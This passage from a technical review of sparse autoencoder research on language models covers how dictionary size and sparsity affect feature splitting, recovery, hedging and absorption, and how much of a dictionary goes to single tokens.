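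The other 879 latents resembled at least one of the smaller SAE's 768 latents. If they represent the same concepts as those 768, this doubling mostly added new directions, and only about 110 of the extra latents divided existing concepts more finely. Training differences alone can't explain the 657 novel latents, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the cut-off.

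A new direction isn't necessarily a new concept, though. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three. With only two directions, the cosine is 0.71, and the latent narrowly counts as a reconstruction latent. Leask and colleagues also didn't compare how often the two groups of latents fire, so their result doesn't show that the new directions represent rarer concepts.

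### Latents made of other latents

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

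An L1 penalty favours a larger dictionary that has latents for combinations of concepts. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, two separate latents reconstruct a blue square perfectly with a total activation of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions does so with only √2, or about 1.41. The blue-square latent fires less often than a latent for blue would, so a rarely firing latent can stand for a combination of common concepts.

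To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy and German. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of a latent's parts to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

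The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. By a rough calculation, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 6% in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, so the shared parts are real. The remaining 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 latents for 49,152 directions, too few to give each such difference its own latent.

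Its latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each of its decoder directions with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that small SAEs are incomplete and that the latents of large SAEs are often not basic, so researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They leave open whether basic units exist, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

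### A theorem about which features an SAE recovers

Peng and colleagues start from the assumption that basic features do exist, and ask what SAEs of different sizes should then learn. Their postulate is a precise form of the strong linear representation hypothesis. Every activation x is a sum

x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_F a_F,

where F is the total number of features, a_i is the direction of feature i, and z_i is its strength, which is never negative. At most K of the strengths are above zero on any input. No combination of up to 2K directions may come close to cancelling out, which guarantees that each activation has only one description in terms of K features.

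Their first theorem shows that this description is the only efficient one if every set of K features can occur together and the strengths vary freely. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can reproduce all activations exactly with fewer than K active latents, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs.

In the blue-square example, nine combined latents represent each object with one active latent instead of two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the example breaks its assumptions, since no object is both blue and red, and both strengths are fixed. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently between 0 and 1, a single blue-square latent can't match both, and it leaves an eighth of the activation's average squared length unexplained. Whether combined latents are efficient therefore depends on how much the strengths of real features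 vary relative to each other.

The second theorem, the "recovery principle", covers SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. Rank the features by frequency and let m be the number of latents. The total frequency of the features beyond rank m is

T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_F.

Feature i is recovered if

p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or F. Recovery means that some decoder direction has a cosine with a_i above a chosen level below 1, and that some latent detects the feature with an F1 above that level. A stricter level requires a larger C.

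The proof uses the fact that an SAE could always represent the m most common features and ignore the rest. The lowest possible loss is therefore at most proportional to T(m), and a nearly optimal SAE can't do much worse. Poorly reconstructing the inputs that contain feature i would add a loss proportional to p_i. If p_i is large enough compared with T(m), a nearly optimal SAE must reconstruct most of those inputs well.

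The SAE can then reconstruct inputs accurately only if its latents point in the right directions. Suppose each input contains two features. To reconstruct inputs about gold and France, whatever the strength of each feature, the SAE needs two latents that span the same plane as those features. For inputs about gold and jewellery, it needs two latents that span another plane. The planes meet only along the direction for gold, so the latent that both pairs share must point in that direction.

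### How many features does the theorem guarantee?

For frequencies that follow a power law with s above 1, T(m) is roughly proportional to m^(−(s−1)). The condition then becomes i^(−s) ≥ constant × m^(−(s−1)), so the guaranteed features are those with

i ≤ constant × m^(1−1/s).

At s = 1.5, the exponent 1 − 1/s is one third. Ignoring the constant, the theorem guarantees 16 features for an SAE with 4,096 latents and about 51 for one with 131,072. The larger dictionary has 32 times as many latents but about three times as many guaranteed features, so these features make up a smaller share of its latents.

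The guarantee is even weaker when s is lower. Under Zipf's law (s = 1), with a million features and m = 100,000 latents, the features beyond rank m together occur 2.3 times as often as the most common feature. If C is 1 or more, the theorem then guarantees nothing. In practice s may be lower still, since firing frequencies in Gemma Scope suggested a value below 1, though they are an unreliable guide.

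The theorem guarantees a minimum number of recovered features for any nearly optimal SAE. Peng and colleagues simulated 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight active at a time, and trained SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 latents. These SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, and some mismatch between the SAE's sparsity and the true number of active features did little harm.

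However, all of these SAEs used TopK. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 artificial features, TopK was the only one of four designs that recovered more than a small share of them. The theorem applies only to SAEs whose loss is close to the lowest possible, and training doesn't always get that close.

### Tests on text embeddings

The recovery principle predicts that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, because the most common features stay above the threshold as m grows. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which search systems use to find related texts. They embedded about 90 million questions, answers and passages, and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. They increased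 k, the number of active latents, from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew.

Latents were matched one to one between SAEs, with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 required for a match. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. When activations were compared instead of decoder directions, the shares were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

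They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs from different random starting weights, which gives a useful comparison:

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger SAE | Number of larger SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 8 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 5 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 2 |

A latent in a 32,768-latent SAE is almost as likely to reappear in both larger SAEs as in a second SAE of the same size. Most of the missing matches at this size may therefore come from randomness in training rather than from splitting. Training is much more repeatable at 512 latents, so most of the latents that disappear there probably do so because the dictionary grew.

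More frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent had an 80% to 92% chance of firing more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one. Peng and colleagues counted only activations above the SAE's median strength as firing. The relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

The larger SAEs also had about as many frequently firing latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. Peng and colleagues compared this with k-means clustering of the same vectors, which assigns each text to exactly one cluster. Each new k-means cluster has to take texts from existing ones, and the clusters became smaller throughout the size range. This difference is evidence that larger SAEs do more than divide common concepts, although the limit of k active latents partly determines how firing frequencies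 can change with SAE size.

A second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that occur often in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five data mixtures and found that 26% to 59% of directions matched between mixtures. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%. Latents that fired often in both mixtures were the most likely to match. Some mixtures shared datasets, which probably raised the highest figures.

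### General latents that disappear and return

The theorem for independent features doesn't apply to a hierarchy, in which a specific feature such as "dog" never occurs without a general one such as "pet". Peng and colleagues proved a third theorem for families of one general feature and two specific ones. Each family needs three latents, so an SAE with m latents has room for m/3 families. It recovers all three features of a family if the general feature is common enough compared with the total frequency of the families that don't fit. The theorem guarantees which inputs each latent fires on, but not the latent's direction. Because "dog" always comes with "pet", an SAE can subtract some of the pet direction from the dog latent's direction and still produce the same reconstruction by having the pet latent fire more strongly on dogs.

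If this is right, a general latent that splits in a larger SAE should reappear in an even larger one. Peng and colleagues tested SAEs on the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the best single latent using half of the data and measured its F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

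Words that begin with "a" show the predicted disappearance and return. For the Gemini SAE's best latent for these words, the table gives the share of words it fired on:

| Latents in the SAE | k | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words instead. The largest SAE had these specific latents and a general one that still fired on nearly all the words.

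Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", which are latents that mix several basic features. Suppose a family consists of "pet", "cat" and "dog", each with strength 1 when present, so that a cat has the activation pet + cat. The best latents depend on how many the SAE uses for the family:

| Latents for the family | Decoder directions, before rescaling | Active per animal | Squared error | Does one latent fire on every pet? |
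|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 | Yes |

In this example, two latents already reduce the error to zero, so a third doesn't help. A third latent helps only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately, as the theorem assumes. It also requires a second latent to be active for each animal. If the sparsity limit doesn't allow this, the SAE keeps two combined latents however large it grows.

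### Is tight sparsity to blame?

Peng and colleagues think splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. When they retrained some of the smaller SAEs with k = 128, the value used for the largest, the "a" latent was no longer temporarily lost.

This is good evidence that k matters, but it weakens the case that size alone brings general latents back. In the original series, k was four times as high in the two largest SAEs as in the four smallest, so the return could be due to the higher k. With k held constant, the general latents didn't disappear, so there was no return to observe. Peng and colleagues also didn't retrain the SAE with 2,048 latents, where the table shows a clear split, so a brief dip around that size could have gone unnoticed.

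In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated the effect of k in a simpler setting. They trained an SAE on five artificial features, two of which were active on average, but set its L0 to 1.8. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four took on part of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they took on part of the opposite direction, and without any correlation they did not mix features. Stronger correlations produced more mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that many commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

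Raising k has drawbacks too. At 4,096 latents, increasing k from 32 to 128 lowered the share of Gemini latents that persisted in every larger SAE from 73% to 59%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report that an L0 that is too high produces mixed latents of a different kind. Peng and colleagues suggest that k should grow with the dictionary, but the theory doesn't provide a way to find the right value for a real model.

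A looser limit may not be enough if the SAE has an L1 penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that an optimal dictionary with this penalty never contains a latent that fires only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction. Such a dictionary therefore can't have one latent that fires on all pets and another that fires on all dogs. The SAE has to divide pets into separate groups or stop the pet latent from firing on dogs, which is called absorption (see the next section).

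In the pet example, separate latents for "pet" and "cat" have a total activation of 2, while a combined latent has 1.41. Because the reconstruction is perfect either way, the combined latent has the lower loss at any penalty weight λ above zero. The same argument applies whenever two latents with different directions fire together, so splitting continues as long as spare latents remain. In the limit, every activation that the SAE needs to reconstruct could have its own latent.

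Dorrell's theory assumes an ideal encoder, but it fits at least one real SAE, which was trained on GPT-2 small with an L1 penalty. Among 3,700 of its frequently active latents, none of the 14 million pairs broke the rule on text like the SAE's training data. Some pairs did break it on code and on French or German Wikipedia, so the test can detect violations.

Peng and colleagues believe that the sparsity penalty on the Sonnet SAEs was too strong. They interpret the cluster of latents around the Golden Gate Bridge, which includes Alcatraz and the Presidio, as molecules that share a basic feature for the area. By Dorrell's argument, a weaker L1 penalty wouldn't let the general latent coexist with the specific ones in an optimal dictionary. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so once k is large enough, it gains nothing from combining them.

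### How far do the two views conflict?

Both groups find that larger SAEs keep many directions from smaller ones and add new ones. They disagree about whether combined latents would go away in a better SAE, and Leask and colleagues' experiments don't test this. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for all their GPT-2 SAEs, and L0 rose only from 35 to 44 as the dictionary grew from 768 to 98,304 latents. Peng and colleagues would expect combined latents under these conditions, and so would Dorrell.

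However, persistence doesn't prove that a latent is basic, since two SAEs can learn the same combination. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for basic features, which they acknowledge is an approximation. They didn't train a meta-SAE to test whether those latents break down further.

Leask and colleagues describe the latents of a large SAE as sums of a few directions like those in a small one. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, describing latents of small SAEs as sums of latents from a large one. For example, a latent for "transform" in their SAE with 4,096 latents was close to a weighted sum of 17 latents from the largest SAE, including separate ones for the Transformers films and toys, electrical transformers, and change in general.

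Arithmetic alone isn't enough to determine which latents are basic. A blue-square latent is the sum of "blue" and "square", but adding the latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles also gives a direction dominated by blue. The "transform" latent looks like a mixture because its parts have unrelated meanings. The Einstein latent is harder to classify because a language model could have a feature for Einstein that overlaps with its features for scientists and Germany.

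The two accounts differ on whether a larger dictionary helps recover rare concepts. If Peng and colleagues are right, a larger SAE with a suitable k should keep its latents for common concepts and add latents for rarer ones. If splitting continues without limit, as Dorrell's theory predicts for L1 penalties, the extra latents will keep dividing common concepts. Similarly, in the allocation model described earlier, a few common features that vary in several dimensions can take up most of the dictionary.

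### Do the results carry over to token activations?

Most of the SAEs discussed so far work on the activations of individual tokens, while Peng and colleagues used one embedding per text. An embedding mainly has to represent what the text is about, but a token's activation must also help predict the next token, so it carries information about grammar, position and the exact words nearby. These features may combine in many more ways than topics do, and their strengths may not vary as freely as the theorems require.

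The frequencies aren't comparable either. If texts are a hundred tokens long, a concept that appears once in every thousand texts may occur on only one token in 100,000. The SAEs for embeddings were also trained on each text about 23 times on average, or twice that for the largest Gemini SAE, which gave them more chances to learn rare features than a single pass would.

Evidence from token activations suggests that matching directions can overstate how much two SAEs agree. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares Gemma Scope SAEs that were trained on the same layer of the same model but differ in size or sparsity. In two comparisons, the matched latents had median cosines of 0.90 and 0.87, but only 43% and 39% of the matched pairs fired most strongly on the same token. This test is strict because two tokens can nearly tie for first place, but the result means that latents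 with similar directions in two SAEs may not detect the same thing.

Raising k may also do more harm with token activations. Paulo and Belrose, as well as Lim and colleagues, found that SAEs for small Pythia models were less consistent between training runs when more latents were active. If those SAEs had been too sparse, a higher k should have made their latents more stable. Perhaps k was already high enough, or too high, for models this small.

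Peng and colleagues suggest repeating their tests on the residual stream, the running total of activations that a language model passes from layer to layer. A direct comparison would need TopK SAEs of many sizes trained on one layer, with several values of k at each size. Researchers could then check whether general latents return as the dictionary grows at a fixed k, and whether a meta-SAE can still break down the latents of the largest dictionary.

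## What happens to concepts that get no latent, or only part of one?

When a concept is too rare to get its own latent, several broader latents may represent it together, or a latent for a related concept may take on part of its direction. Whatever these latents don't capture becomes reconstruction error. In feature absorption, a general concept does have a latent, but that latent stops firing on some cases because more specific latents represent them instead. Since only fairly common concepts have specific latents, these gaps should fall on common cases rather than the rarest ones.

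### Expressing a concept through broader latents

Templeton and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no dedicated latent. In their hypothetical example, an SAE has no latent for New York City but has one for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state", which together specify the city. Each broader concept is at least as common as the city, so both could be common enough to get latents even if the city is not.

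The combination captures only what the two latents' directions contain. If the language model also represents something particular to New York City, the SAE loses it unless other latents capture it. Neither latent's description would name the city, so the Sonnet test, which checked for a single latent specific to the concept, would count the city as missing.

Klotz and colleagues found evidence of such combinations in image models. Small groups of latents matched labelled attributes better than single latents did. The advantage was larger for SAEs trained on DINOv2, an image model that learns without captions, than for those trained on CLIP. A search over groups has more chances to find an accidental match, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE. They did not compare rare attributes with common ones, so the result doesn't show that rare concepts depend on combinations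 more often.

### Feature hedging

A missing concept can also distort the latents for related concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied this with an SAE that had one latent for two features at right angles. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one exactly. The decoder's bias, a constant the SAE adds to every reconstruction, contained the other feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency.

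The result changed when the second feature could occur only with the first, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". The second feature occurred 20% of the time that the first did, and the latent's direction included some of it. The latent's cosine similarity with the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity with the first. The SAE had reduced its average error by representing both features imperfectly instead of one perfectly, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging.

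A short calculation shows how hedging depends on frequency. Let q be the share of the general feature's occurrences that include the specific one, and let both features have strength 1. Ignoring biases and the sparsity penalty, the single direction with the lowest error lies at an angle θ from the general feature, where

tan 2θ = 2q / (1 − q).

At q = 0.2, the specific feature's part of the direction is 0.24 times as large as the general feature's, which agrees with the experiment. For small q, the ratio is about q, so a concept that makes up 1% of the general feature's occurrences contributes about 1% as much to the direction. Even if a hundred such concepts shared all the occurrences equally, the latent would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the general feature. Hedging is therefore mainly a problem when a fairly common concept lacks a latent.

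Hedging can also occur when features are correlated but not strictly hierarchical. When the second feature was more likely to occur with the first, the single latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty (0.001) but not under a strong one (0.1). When the second feature was less likely to occur with the first, the latent included some of the opposite of the second feature's direction, and a stronger penalty didn't help. With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features perfectly.

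To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 latents to each SAE, and continued training. They also continued training a copy of each SAE on the same text without adding latents. If an old latent had included part of a concept, it should lose that part once the concept gets its own latent. They measured how much the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift along random directions.

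Hedging was far greater in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it remained above zero even in the largest SAE, which had 65,536. Random directions may be too lenient a baseline, because training probably moves all decoder directions mostly within the dimensions where activations vary most. In a single case that is easier to interpret, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

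### What ends up in the reconstruction error

When a missing concept occurs, the other latents reconstruct part of the activation, and the rest goes into the error x − x̂. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the unexplained part of activations "dark matter". They model an SAE with m latents as learning the m most common features, so that its error is

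x − x̂ = (z_(m+1) a_(m+1) + … + z_F a_F) + mistakes + dense part.

The sum in brackets contains the features without a latent, each with strength z_i and direction a_i. The mistakes come from the SAE's imperfect versions of the features it learned. The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

If the missing features have directions nearly at right angles to the learned ones, a linear function of the activation should be able to predict their part of the error. The part caused by the SAE's own mistakes should be harder to predict this way because its encoder is not linear. Engels and colleagues tested this on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. A linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A second linear function predicted 70% to 95% of the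 variance in the error's squared length.

In the middle layers of Gemma, adding latents at a fixed L0 shrank only the part of the SAE error that a linear function could predict. The other part stayed about the same size. Larger SAEs presumably reduce the error by learning more features, so the features still missing should be in the predictable part. Training new SAEs on each part gave some support for this. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable.

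These differences are small, and the method for separating the two parts doesn't always work. It performed well on artificial activations built from a real SAE's latents, where Engels and colleagues could hide latents and add noise in known amounts. It failed on sums of 100,000 random directions with power-law frequencies, where the estimate of the unpredictable part changed with the number of missing features even when they added no noise. They suggest that random directions lack some structure that real features have.

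The sizes of the two parts are also weak evidence about the rarest concepts, because those concepts occur too rarely to add much to the average error. Engels and colleagues assumed that SAEs learn the most common features first and did not check which concepts were in the error.

### A latent for words beginning with S

A general latent can have gaps even when its concept is common. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this with first letters because everyone agrees on the right answer. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained linear classifiers to read the letter from the word's activation. They then compared each classifier with the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it, and found that no SAE matched the classifiers at identifying first letters.

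One latent, number 6510 in an early layer, seemed to detect words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the language model could spell the word and the classifier classified its first letter correctly. Latent 1085, which detects "short" in its various spellings, fired instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

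Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the "short" latent had absorbed the general "starts with S" feature and that the language model used this information. Setting the latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other latent did. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

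The paper reproduced the effect with four artificial features at right angles to each other and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of activations and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of the two features' directions. The other two features, which remained independent, were unaffected.

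### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation. Let g be the direction of a general feature and s the direction of a specific feature that never occurs without it. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
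| General | g − δs | g |
| Specific | s | s + δg |

On a word with only the general feature, the activation is g. The general latent fires with strength 1, and the reconstruction is exact. On "short", the activation is g + s. The general latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the specific one with strength 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s.

This is also exact for any δ. But the total activation on "short" falls from 2 without absorption to 1 with full absorption. If the specific feature has frequency p_s, absorption lowers the average L1 penalty by λδp_s, where λ is the penalty's weight. Full absorption therefore has the lowest loss, and it uses one fewer active latent whenever the specific feature occurs.

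Most implementations fix the length of the decoder directions, but the proof doesn't. With a fixed length of 1, the total would fall only to 1.41, as with the blue-square latent, but full absorption would still be best. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE limits the number of active latents, and absorption frees one of them for something else. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a small BatchTopK SAE too.

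Absorption is often only partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent still fired weakly alongside the specific latent, which let the SAE correct for the variation. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1. Absorption can also occur when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. When the general feature accompanied the specific one only 95% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on activations with both.

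Hedging and absorption can affect the same pair of features, depending on whether the specific one has a latent:

| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Does the specific feature have a latent? | No | Yes |
| What goes wrong in the general latent? | Its direction includes some of the specific feature | It fires weakly or not at all when the specific feature is present |
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
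| Effect of a larger dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

### Are the gaps in common cases or rare ones?

Absorbing the general feature requires a latent for the specific word, which the SAE is unlikely to have for words well below the frequency threshold. The S latent should therefore fire normally on those words. Above the threshold, the saving λδp_s grows with the word's frequency, so training should favor absorption most for the most common words.

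The gaps could therefore matter more in ordinary text than one would expect from their number. Suppose 1,000 words begin with a certain letter, their frequencies follow Zipf's law, and the 20 most common have latents that fully absorb the letter. The general latent would miss only 2% of the words, but 48% of the occurrences of all 1,000 words.

The evidence is consistent with this prediction but doesn't test it directly. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, which have room for latents for more individual words, and in sparser SAEs, where saving an active latent should be more useful. But any explanation in which specific latents cause the gaps would predict more absorption in wider SAEs, whatever the frequency of the missed words. The results vary widely by letter, and Chanin and colleagues did not break them down by word frequency.

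A direct test would rank the words that begin with each letter by their frequency in the SAE's training text and check which ones the general latent misses. It would also need to check whether each word has its own latent, since a general latent can miss a rare word for other reasons, such as a weak signal in the activation.

The measure that Chanin and colleagues used probably misses many cases of absorption. They first found the latent or latents that best detect a letter, then looked for words that the linear classifier got right but on which none of those latents fired. A word counted as absorbed only if one other latent pointed partly in the classifier's direction and had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the classifier got right. The measure leaves out partial absorption and cases where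 several latents share the general feature. It also works only in the first 18 layers of Gemma-2-2B, because by later layers the model has already moved the information about the letter to the position where it answers.

Since the test words come from the model's vocabulary, common and rare words count equally. If absorption mainly affects common words, its rate in running text would be higher than the reported rate.

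Frequency also affects which level of sparsity works best. For many letters, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 30 to 50, but for rare letters such as z, it peaked at the lowest L0.

### A phase boundary for families of concepts

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" to mean that one general direction replaces separate directions for specific concepts. They ask when an SAE should, for example, represent apple, banana and pear by a shared "fruit" direction instead of a direction for each. In the first-letter experiments, by contrast, absorption means that a general latent loses cases to specific ones.

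In their model, each member of the family has the direction v + αr_i. The shared direction v and the individual directions r_i all have length 1 and are at right angles, and α sets how different the members are. If k members are present at once, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their individual directions. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent:

- with a latent for each member, the error is zero and the loss is λk
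- with only the shared latent, the loss is α²k + λ

The shared latent is cheaper when λ is above

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1).

For α = 0.5, this boundary is 0.5 when two members are present and 0.31 when five are. When only one is present, the individual latents always have the lower loss, so there is no boundary. Only one member is usually present when the members are words, since a token can't be both "apple" and "pear". The comparison also places no limit on the number of latents and gives every member the same frequency, so it can't show which members of a family a limited dictionary would leave out.

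The formula was accurate to within about 5% in all 30 artificial settings that Zhang and colleagues tried. They tested this by comparing the losses of the two strategies directly, without training any SAEs. When they trained TopK SAEs, the switch happened close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

In a test on the language model Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues committed in advance to measuring how often the members of a family shared the same most active SAE latent. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between this measure and the estimated boundary, but found +0.41. They attribute the failure mainly to the effect of family size on the measure.

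They then developed a measure that compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the family's shared direction and its members' directions. They fixed the method before applying it to new families, and controlled for family size. As predicted, the correlations were negative, at −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11. They did not appear for groups of unrelated words.

Testing on new families makes a coincidence less likely, but the measure differed between the two layers, and both versions were chosen after the original test failed. The controls also don't match words by frequency. Common words are more likely to have their own latents, so differences in frequency between families could produce some of the correlation. Adding the shared direction to the model's activations changed its answers by the same amount as adding a member's direction, so this experiment couldn't distinguish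 the two either.

Zhang and colleagues also rule out hedging because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they examined were closely aligned, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But close alignment doesn't rule out hedging, because Chanin and colleagues found that hedging changes both directions in roughly the same way. A mismatch between the directions is a sign of absorption in the first-letter sense.

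### How Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption

Matryoshka SAEs remove much of the incentive for absorption, because each nested group of latents has to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. If the general latent is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in a later one, the first group's reconstruction error would increase whenever the general latent failed to fire on "short".

Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs on a small language model trained on simple children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and a general one that still fired on them.

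They also trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using nested groups that started with the first 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the results on the first-letter task and the reconstruction compare as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The loss in reconstruction is expected, because keeping the general latent active on "short" uses one more active latent than an ordinary SAE would. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure whether this leaves fewer latents for rare concepts, and the tests on artificial data described earlier gave conflicting results on how well Matryoshka SAEs recover features.

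The small early groups also cause more hedging, since each has to work as a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging against absorption by giving the early groups less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder direction and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight could make them cancel. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with five groups, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several measures compared with ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low. On one test of how well an SAE separates two concepts, higher weights for the early groups gave better results, and the researchers could not explain why.

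Unequal frequencies prevent a perfect balance. In an artificial test with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the first group almost eliminated both problems. Chanin and colleagues then gave the specific features probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5. At the best weight they found, 0.17, the general latent still included some of the most common specific feature, and the rarest was slightly absorbed. All three specific features had their own latents, so this doesn't contradict the prediction that concepts without a latent can't cause absorption. Frequencies in text vary far more than the 25-fold range in this test, and Chanin and colleagues suggest that SAEs may need to learn a separate balance for each latent.

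## How much of a dictionary is spent on individual tokens?

Every activation an SAE reconstructs belongs to a position with one current token, and a few common tokens fill a large share of positions. Under the allocation model, token identities should therefore be among the first features an SAE learns. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35–45% of latents in SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They moved this information into a separate table, which improved reconstruction but left the dictionary without information that the language model uses.

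### Why the current token dominates

An activation depends on all the text up to its position, but it often resembles what the current token would produce alone. Dooms and Wilhelm ran single tokens through several models, preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and compared the results with activations from 38,000 longer prompts. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one, even in Gemma 2B, with its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate an activation at any layer.

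Many short sequences in OpenWebText also occur over a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. So an SAE can lower its loss far more by reconstructing "of the" well than by capturing a particular combination of distant words.

Context still makes up a large part of an activation. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current activation. They also trained a network to split Gemma-2-2B's activations into a part predictable from context and a new part. The predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction by vector length, but alone it explained only 11–17% of the variance. The new part explained 64–66%. This suggests that context contributes a large, slowly changing component, while most of the difference between one activation and the next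 comes from the new token.

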